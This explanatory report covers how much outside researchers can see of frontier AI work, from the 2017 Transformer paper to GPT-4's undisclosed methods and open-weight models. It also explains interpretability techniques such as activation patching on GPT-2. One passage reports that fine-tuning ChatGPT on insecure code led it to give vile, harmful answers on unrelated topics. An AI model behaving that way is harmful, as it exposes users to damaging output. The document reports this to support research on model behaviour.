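# Access to frontier AI research outside large companies: published interpretability work, open models and academic progress

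## The claim of March 2024 and the kinds of access it concerns

The few companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, decide how much of that work outsiders can see. Sometimes they publish a paper explaining a method or release the model itself as a file to download. Often they do neither, and outsiders can only send the model questions over the internet. Universities, nonprofit groups and independent researchers depend on what the companies release, and people disagree about how much good research they can still do. In March 2024, two researchers at these companies said that the best work was probably going unpublished and that academics would do better to study how models work internally.

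In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A little over three hours in, Patel asked who was thinking well about multimodality, long context and agents. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. A model with long context can take in a very long input at once, such as a whole code base, and use it in its answer. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many actions in a row towards a goal, with little human supervision.

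Douglas found the question tough. He said that people at the big labs now look for insight inside their own organisations, and that their beliefs about the next few years are hard to share. Bricken said, "If it works well, it's probably not being published." Patel recalled hearing much the same complaint in an earlier conversation, from someone who missed the student habit of reading piles of papers.

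Douglas then said that academics used to get a signal from the big labs about what would work at scale, but now struggled to find it and so had trouble telling which problems matter. He wished more of them would go into interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. People outside could follow that field, he said, because Anthropic deliberately published all its interpretability research and the work did not need "ridiculous resources". He did not know why dozens of academic departments weren't trying to follow. Bricken thought this was already changing. He credited Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had promoted the field with great success, and remembered that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, had made the same case four or five years earlier to much less receptive audiences.

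The exchange contains four claims that later events can test:

1. Companies do not publish the methods that succeed in multimodality, long context and agents.
2. Outside researchers therefore choose their problems badly.
3. Outsiders can do worthwhile interpretability research with modest means.
4. Few academic departments were doing it in early 2024.

All of this was testimony from two men who knew the field from inside and had recently been outsiders. Douglas had run AI experiments at night while working as a consultant, using computing time that Google grants to outside researchers, and Bricken came from graduate work in computational neuroscience. But neither counted papers or departments, and they were answering quick questions at the end of a long conversation. Douglas had also said earlier in the interview that he read much less widely than before he joined Google, which makes him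 a weaker witness on whether research worth reading was still being published. Bricken's team was trying to hire. By May 2025, when Patel interviewed the pair again in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas had joined Bricken at Anthropic.

The 2024 interview gives a good example of an unpublished method. Google had published a paper on its long-context model, and Douglas, who worked at Google, willingly discussed the results, including a test in which the model learned an obscure human language from material in its input. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of its input to one another, requires computation that grows roughly with the square of the input's length. Patel asked how, given this, Google could handle inputs of a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Douglas replied, "Well, who knows what Google is doing for its long context game?" Google had published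 its results but not this part of its method. The claim about unpublished methods is only interesting if "publish" means giving enough detail for another group to repeat the work, so a long paper full of test scores would not refute it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network made of a long series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever anyone types. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they differ with every input. A researcher who has the weights can run the model and read the activations for any sentence. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, so a series of checkpoints lets a researcher examine the model as it was when only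 partly trained.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Bricken gave a round figure of 50,000 for the size of the vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 per cent gives a penalty of about 4.6, and a probability of 50 per cent gives about 0.7. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

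Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen data, such as exemplary conversations or, in an example from Bengio and colleagues, radiological images.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers and gets a score for each. The score may reflect what human judges prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is right. In the 2025 interview, Bricken explained that a model gets feedback at every token in pretraining, but may get only one piece of feedback after many steps in reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 family of models, divides the work into generating the attempts and computing the changes to the weights, and reports that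 generating takes most of the time and energy.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its model of the same name, also gives the size of each training stage. It lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material in areas like mathematics and code, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to extend the context to 65,000 tokens. The long-context stage thus took less than 2 per cent of the tokens. Companies that keep their methods private withhold this sort of detail, which is easy to use once published but may take many failed training runs to discover independently.

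### Evidence at scale

Douglas thought academics had lost the signal about whether a method that works in small models still works in very large ones. Earlier in the interview, he described how labs get it. Researchers try an idea in a small model, then in somewhat larger ones, and fit a line to the results to predict how the full-sized model will perform. OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows a curve of this kind. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and a change that helps at small scale can do harm at large scale. Labs keep paying for big training runs partly to learn things they can't learn any other way. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power.

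A university group can produce only the first few points on such a curve, so academics are plausibly worse off when companies stop sharing their results. If a group has twenty ideas for a better way to handle long inputs, and a company already knows that fifteen of them fail in large models but doesn't say so, the group may spend years on those fifteen.

It's less clear that this was the main thing holding academics back. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), published five months before the interview, reports on conversations with twelve AI researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said that access to suitable models often decided which projects they took on. One said their lab had done other work in place of entire projects it might have pursued with better access. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour,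 which was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune. These researchers knew what they wanted to study but couldn't get the models they needed. If their situation was typical, downloadable models would have helped academics more than published methods. Twelve interviews can't show how typical it was, but they suggest that academics may have chosen poor topics because they lacked access to models rather than because they had poor judgement.

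### Levels of access

People who write about AI audits usually borrow their terms for access from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune. It adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. These labels are useful, but their definitions vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, so it is safer to describe the specific access an outsider has than to rely on the label alone.

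In the table, API access means sending inputs from a program to a model on its owner's computers and receiving its outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as a mention of a certain city.

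| Level | What outsiders have | A question they can answer | A question they cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | An account of a method or its results | Does the method help a small model of their own? | Does the company's model perform as the paper reports? |
| API | Outputs for the inputs they send | How often does the model get medical questions wrong? | What happens in its activations when it gets one wrong? |
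| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus a version trained further on their examples | Does training on insecure code change its answers on other subjects? | Which weights changed, and how? |
| Open weights | The weights, on computers they control | Does a behaviour stop when they suppress one feature? | Which pretraining documents taught the model that behaviour? |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code, usually checkpoints | When in pretraining did an ability appear, and after which data? | Does the same recipe work in a frontier model? |
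| Unreleased internal model | Whatever the company reports about it | Is a proof that the company credits to the model correct? | How often does the model fail on similar problems? |

An API is enough for a lot of useful work. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that measuring what models do could still yield plenty of easy results, although experiments that needed enough samples for statistical significance could be expensive for a university. Explaining why models behave as they do is harder. One author had explained a model's odd behaviour on the assumption that its maker had trained it with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that it hadn't, and the explanations no longer held. Companies also often withdraw older models when new ones come out, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), and then nobody outside can repeat the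 experiments done on them.

Fine-tuning lets outsiders change a model as well as observe it, sometimes with surprising results. In 2025, Bricken gave the example of an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on code with security flaws, and the model began giving vile and harmful answers to many other kinds of questions. He thought most people would not have predicted this. A researcher with only API access can show that it happens and vary the training examples to see what triggers it, but needs the weights to find what changed inside the model.

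Even with a fully open model, permission to repeat a training run is of little use without the computers to do it. The makers of Olmo 3 released the text they trained on and the larger pools they drew it from, which hold 9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone. Anyone can search that data for the source of a behaviour. But they also generated artificial training data on a supercomputer, which few departments could do. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts that job at about 4.9 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's use of one AI chip.

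Models that companies use themselves and have not released are at the other end of the range. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a lab's employees can use and what outside researchers can use, and warns that the gap might widen. Its main concern is a loss of labour, because if AI systems can do research, people without the best systems get less of it done, whatever their subject.

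### What interpretability requires

Douglas's advice to academics depends on a condition that he did not mention. Interpretability needs a model's insides. A typical experiment is an ablation: the researcher sets some of the activations to zero, or to their average value, and watches whether the behaviour changes. No ordinary API allows that. Bucknall and Trager went through 66 AI safety papers, 25 of them on interpretability. Of those 25, 14 studied models that belonged to the researchers' own organisation, 9 studied models that anyone could download, and 2 mixed their sources. None relied on an API alone. (The sample consists of papers from five AI organisations and papers that cite them, so it can't tell us how many university departments were in the field.)

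Anthropic published its interpretability research but did not release Claude's weights. Academics could read how the experiments worked, but to run similar ones they had to use another organisation's model. The modest cost that Douglas had in mind is the cost of studying an existing model, which somebody else must have paid for and given away.

The published work was also not quite up to date. Ten minutes before Douglas praised Anthropic's openness, Bricken had said that his team had shared some results on an eight-layer model and had since "scaled up quite a lot past that". But the delay could be short. In April 2024, *Update on how we train SAEs*, by Conerly, Templeton, Bricken and others, described improvements to the training of sparse autoencoders, the small networks Anthropic uses to break activations down into features. It called the new setup a significant improvement on the one Anthropic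 had published before, and outside groups could use it directly. Google had offered nothing comparable when Patel asked about long context.

The more serious difficulty was that the models outsiders could inspect were less capable. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees studied how models keep track of words that stand in for other words, as x and y do in algebra. GPT-4 did this easily, but its weights were private. A downloadable model with 20 billion weights struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth explaining the mechanism of a model that could not really do the task. This objection was strong in 2023 but weakens as downloadable models improve. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

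## From open papers to reports without methods, 2017 to 2024

Douglas thought academics had lost a signal from the big labs. They had that signal in 2017, when a team at Google published the Transformer, the design that almost every later language model has used. A student could rebuild the team's model in a few days. In March 2023, OpenAI described GPT-4, its best model, in a report of about a hundred pages that left out how the company had built it. By then, most outsiders could no longer have repeated the best work even with a full description, because training had become too expensive.

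### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network first used for translation. Most earlier translation networks worked through a sentence one word at a time, so each step could not start until the previous one finished. A transformer uses attention to process the whole input at once.

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the input by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the token then receives a mixture of all the values in those proportions. With one row per token, the whole calculation is

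Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key. Every query meets every key, which is why long inputs are so expensive.

Vaswani and colleagues explained the reason for even a small step, the division by √d. If the numbers in a query and a key are random, with a variance of 1, the sum of their products has a variance of d. Without the division, long keys therefore produce large scores, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and training almost stops. A reader who had only the test results would have had to work this out alone.

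The paper also gave the training data (public collections of translated sentences), the settings and the results of changing parts of the design. For example, using one attention calculation per layer instead of several in parallel lowered a standard translation score by 0.9 points. The team also released its code. Training the bigger model took three and a half days on eight chips, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that renting the hardware for that run would cost between $289 and $981.

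Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of their earlier projects. Training its model once cost $52 to $175, but developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months and cost $103,000 to $350,000, about 2,000 times as much. A good methods section saves readers most of that experimentation, which makes it valuable to both academics and competitors.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

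OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, broke with the custom of open release in February 2019. Its new model, GPT-2, was a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019) with a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

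OpenAI knew others could reproduce the model. It wanted to limit who did so first and give researchers time to discuss what to publish. It released larger versions in May and August and let selected universities study the largest one. In November it published the full weights, reporting that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model divided people from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it on the ground that fake text had never been so easy to make, when people relied heavily on social media for the truth. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right, but objected to hints of danger without evidence.

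By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but later decided against it. Two master's students at Brown University did release theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided, and that the two students had never worked on language models before.

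Withholding GPT-2 therefore caused a delay of some months. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The secrecy about data had a lasting effect. Gokaslan and colleagues could not find out how OpenAI had filtered its web pages, and their attempts to reach the paper's authors failed. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, but it was not a full replication because they trained it on different data. Their substitute dataset, OpenWebText, became a standard dataset. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone.

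Old models also become cheaper to reproduce over time. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent of GPT-2 on a single rented machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By then the best models were far larger, and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) disclosed most details of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the number of layers and weights, the batch sizes, the learning rates and the proportions of the training data, though they identified two of their data sources only as collections of books from the internet. They also explained how to estimate the computation used in training. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating how to correct the weights triples the total, so training takes about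 6 FLOP per weight per token. For 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is more than 13,000 times as much as the larger translation model needed in 2017. Training GPT-3 on the same eight chips would have taken about 130 years. A bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and when Brown and colleagues found it, retraining was too expensive even for OpenAI. They instead measured the overlap for each test and dropped several tests from the paper.

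*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) quotes a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 who compared the work on the model to a large particle-accelerator experiment. But GPT-3 belonged to one company, unlike an accelerator, which physicists at many universities share. OpenAI opened an API in June 2020 and gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: sales would pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model, and a company can cut off a customer who misuses an API but cannot take back a downloaded file (OpenAI, 2020). A programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and accepted very few at first.

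For about two more years, companies kept publishing the basic figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has a table listing the number of weights, training tokens and training FLOP for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, including Google's PaLM, which took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Academics still had this information after they had lost the means to act on it at full scale.

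### How far universities fell behind

The gap between companies and universities had opened before language models grew so large. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, counted 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated 2012 as a turning point because a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won a major image-recognition contest that year. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and they used the pattern at the other 47 to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have had at the AI conferences without the breakthrough. They then compared that estimate with the actual number.

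A group of 46 large technology companies had about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted, and the fifty top-ranked universities had about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 had about 14 fewer than predicted, and those ranked 301 to 500 had nearly 6 fewer, though their actual number of papers may still have grown. Most of the companies' additional papers were written jointly with universities, especially the top fifty.

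The timing is convincing, because Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they ran the same analysis on software-engineering conferences or moved the breakthrough to 2009. It's much harder to say that computing power was the cause. After 2012, graphics chips, large private datasets and people who understood neural networks became more valuable at the same time, and big companies had more of each. Ahmed and Wahed themselves cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

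The two published further figures with Neil Thompson of MIT in *Science* in 2023. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies were therefore building almost all of the largest models, but most papers at leading conferences still had no industry author. These trends have no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether academics were unable to build large models or preferred to do something else.

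Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and identified those that used more computation than three quarters of models from the same period. Academic labs made about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion weights released in 2022, universities made one without a partner.

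Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academic-only teams wrote a smaller share of the papers on topics where abstracts mentioned computing more often. This is consistent with expensive computing driving academics out, but the same pattern would appear if companies moved into commercially promising topics that happened to need large computers.

Their evidence on openness is thinner. From a sample of 94 papers on new models, they estimated that all-academic teams had about an 81 per cent chance of releasing their code, and all-industry teams about 49 per cent. With so few papers, the true difference could be slight or very large. Code release also became more common over the period they studied, which ended in 2021. Such figures cover only published papers, so they leave out a company that publishes nothing about its best model.

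Many researchers had meanwhile turned to models that companies gave away. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. When Douglas suggested that academics should take existing models apart, many were already doing so with BERT.

### Open models from outside the leading labs

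Leahy then co-founded EleutherAI in 2020, a group of volunteers who set out to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. They assembled the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes. They released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, in March 2021; GPT-J, with 6 billion, that June; and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Anyone could download the weights, the code and the data. But the volunteers depended on computers that companies lent them, and their largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

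BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, did match GPT-3's size. Its model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022 with 176 billion weights, after about a million GPU-hours on a French public supercomputer. The group also published the preparatory experiments that companies usually keep private. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes tests on models with 1.3 billion weights, a size the researchers chose to balance computation against the likelihood that the results would hold above 100 billion. They found that a varied, carefully chosen training set helped. They also concluded that a method GPT-3 used to reduce the computation in attention would save almost nothing in a model as large as theirs, because other parts of the network use most of the computation at that size. A publicly funded project had thus produced the kind of evidence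 at scale that Douglas later thought academics were missing.

BLOOM was nevertheless weaker in English than the best company models, partly because it had to learn 46 languages. Its timing was also unlucky. In March 2022, the month its training began, DeepMind published a study showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the figures for two DeepMind models. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better, although training the two took nearly the same amount of computation.

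Meta applied this finding and took it further in LLaMA, released in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and took roughly as many GPU-hours as BLOOM. Meta reported that even the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests. The paper listed the sources of the training data, all public, and the proportion from each.

Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had put them on the open internet. Researchers could then run and modify a strong language model on computers they could afford. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts a similar leak in 2022, when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the public could first use it online. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could use freely,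 but its paper no longer gave a breakdown of the training data.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after LLaMA. Its technical report contains many exam and benchmark scores, a discussion of risks and the prediction curve mentioned earlier. About the model itself, the report discloses that it is a transformer, that it learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then fine-tuned it with human feedback. A short passage lists what OpenAI had decided to leave out:

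- the architecture, including the size of the model
- the hardware and the amount of computation
- how the company put together its dataset
- the training method.

OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason for now and that safety would matter more later. Asked why OpenAI had once shared its research more freely, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong." But in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its technology.

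| Model | Weights | Training data | Computation | What outsiders could download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 213 million | Public | Published | Code |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Described but withheld | Known from the authors' comments on Reddit | Weights, in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Partly described, withheld | Published | No weights |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | Documented | Published | Weights and code |
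| LLaMA (2023) | Up to 65 billion | Public sources, listed | Published | Weights, on application |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No weights |

Other companies began doing the same, and by the time of Patel's interview Google was issuing similar reports, including the one on Gemini 1.5 that Douglas discussed. It mattered which companies withheld their methods, because *Who is leading in AI?* found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations underlying language models.

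### Should companies publish their methods?

A company that spends $100 million on training, and much more on finding out how to do it, has a commercial reason to withhold its methods, because publishing them lets rivals use the research without paying for it. Meta, for example, built a better model using the results of experiments that DeepMind had paid for. If companies expect this to happen every time, they may invest less in research. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention benefits of publishing, including recruitment, reputation and keeping rivals from patenting an idea. In 2023 OpenAI evidently thought these benefits too small to justify publishing.

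The safety argument is that nobody can take back dangerous knowledge once it is public, so a delay gives society time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the GPT-2 release as an attempt to gain such time. How well the argument works for GPT-4 depends on who could have used a description of its training method. Criminals and small groups could not have paid for the training run, so the description would have been of little use to them at first. Wealthy companies and governments could have paid, so in the short run the safety argument mostly concerned the same rivals as the commercial argument. But training costs fall, as they did for GPT-2, so smaller groups could eventually afford to use a published method.

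People often confuse the argument for withholding details about a model with the argument for keeping its weights private. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had caught state-linked hackers using its models and stopped them. They could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. That is a good reason to offer a model through an API, but it doesn't justify concealing how many weights the model has.

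Critics reply, first, that outsiders cannot check the company's claims. Brown and colleagues reported finding test questions in GPT-3's training data. The GPT-4 report also describes a search for such overlaps, but nobody outside could repeat it without the data. Soon after the release, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones, which looked like memorisation. Outsiders could test for this through the API, but only OpenAI could check the training data to confirm it or rule it out.

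Critics also argue that secrecy leaves fewer people to find faults, and that those who remain often depend on the company. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics, especially those with tenure, can criticise a model more freely than its maker's employees. They cite the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which reportedly led to one of its Google authors losing their job. Outside testers who need a company's permission have a milder version of the same problem, since they may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, say that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging and checking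 knowledge, but they also describe how secrecy makes it harder for universities to reproduce or contest what companies' models do.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to over some details and more over others. A company could let an independent group search its training data for test questions without telling competitors how it trained the model. But a researcher who wants to know which of twenty ideas for long context fail in large models needs the information a competitor would most like to have, and no arrangement for auditors would provide it.

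## How outsiders entered interpretability, 2020 to 2024

While AI companies were telling the public less about how they built their best models, some of their researchers kept publishing methods for studying how models work internally. Outsiders could repeat much of this work because the effects appeared in models small enough to run on one graphics chip, and anyone could download such models and read their activations. Between 2020 and 2024, Anthropic, nonprofit groups and independent researchers exchanged ideas. By the middle of 2024, the biggest experiments were again too expensive for almost anyone outside a large company, though Google had made the results of one freely available.

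### From image models to language models

In March 2020, Chris Olah and five colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) in the online journal Distill. The essay was about InceptionV1, a public image-recognition network. It claimed that networks consist of features, each of which is a direction in the activations; that weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out a recognisable computation; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and his colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

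Olah and colleagues' best evidence came from neurons that respond to curves. (A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output is one of the activations.) Each of these neurons fires for a curve at a particular angle. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next started. They could tell from the weights how the neurons detected curves, and when they set the weights of a replacement by hand, it behaved much like the original. They invited readers to join the project through a chat server. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), the project's front page, licensed the text and diagrams for anyone to reuse with credit.

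Other neurons had no single clear meaning. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A single connection between two neurons with five meanings each leaves a researcher with 25 possible connections to untangle. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network was spreading features across several neurons to fit more features in, and called this superposition.

Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, where the work turned to language models. The papers appear in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which begins in December 2021 with a mathematical framework for transformers, demonstrated on very small models. In this framework, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the list and adds its output to it. A layer usually contains several parallel attention calculations, called heads, which copy information from one token's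 list to another's. Because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, a researcher can examine what each head contributed.

The next big paper, in March 2022, was about induction heads. Suppose a text contains "Sally Smith" and later "Sally" again. A head in an early layer records at the position of "Smith" that the previous token was "Sally". At the second "Sally", an induction head in a later layer finds that record and makes "Smith" a more likely next token. Anthropic proposed that these heads are the main way a model learns from patterns in its prompt. It also reported a sudden change in the models during training, which anyone with a small model and enough checkpoints could look for.

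Anthropic published exercises and informal talks along with its papers. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's internal software for looking inside its models. Outsiders couldn't use this software, but they could copy the idea.

### Activation patching

Outsiders most often used activation patching, which requires only a model's weights and some carefully chosen sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, from the nonprofit Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known demonstration in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They tried to explain one complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, the first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

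Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

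Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered sentence. Here, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
3. Run it on the altered sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved in the first run.

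If D is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of the patch is

effect = (D in run 3 − D in run 2) / (D in run 1 − D in run 2).

Suppose D is 3.5 for the original sentence and −3.5 for the altered one, and patching one head raises it to 0. The effect is 3.5 / 7, or 0.5, so this head alone restored half of the difference. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the researcher does the third run 144 times, once for each head.

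Activation patching is more precise than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating, or deleting, part of the model damages everything that part does, including any role it has in handling English or recognising a statement about a place. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt finds where the model represents the language.

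The direction of the patch also matters. Putting original activations into the altered run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting altered activations into the original run tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. If a behaviour requires both components A and B, restoring only one won't bring it back, but altering either one will break it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one will bring the behaviour back, but altering only one won't break it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

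Changing a head's output also changes everything computed from it, so basic patching can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes what one chosen component receives from a head and leaves the other heads unchanged. They started from the output and worked backwards.

Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, acted directly on the answer. They gave the right name 59 per cent of their attention on average and copied whatever name they attended to. Four earlier heads steered the name movers away from "John". Still earlier heads, including induction heads, detected that "John" had already appeared. The model therefore found the names, discarded the repeated one and wrote the one that was left.

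The final circuit had 26 attention heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. As they predicted, the model made more errors when a sentence repeated both names, rating the wrong name more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a third "John" instead had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have found these sentences by trial and error.

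The circuit explains the model's normal behaviour well, but it isn't the whole mechanism. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads compensated. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found differences of up to 3.09 on a scale where normal performance is 3.56. They did not work out what the model's components other than heads contributed.

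Zhang and Nanda repeated the search with simpler patching and found only part of the circuit. When they measured the effect by the probability of the right name, swapping names in the altered sentence identified one of the three name movers, and adding random noise identified none. Zhang was a Berkeley researcher interning at Google and Nanda was working independently, so outsiders could check and correct the method as well as use it.

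They were still doing both in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and small model to study why the model sometimes fails. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) shows mathematically that patching one place at a time can miss effects that arise only when several places change together.

### Superposition

Patching shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what the numbers inside them represent. To learn that, researchers had to account for single neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, showed how a network can store more features than it has numbers to store them in.

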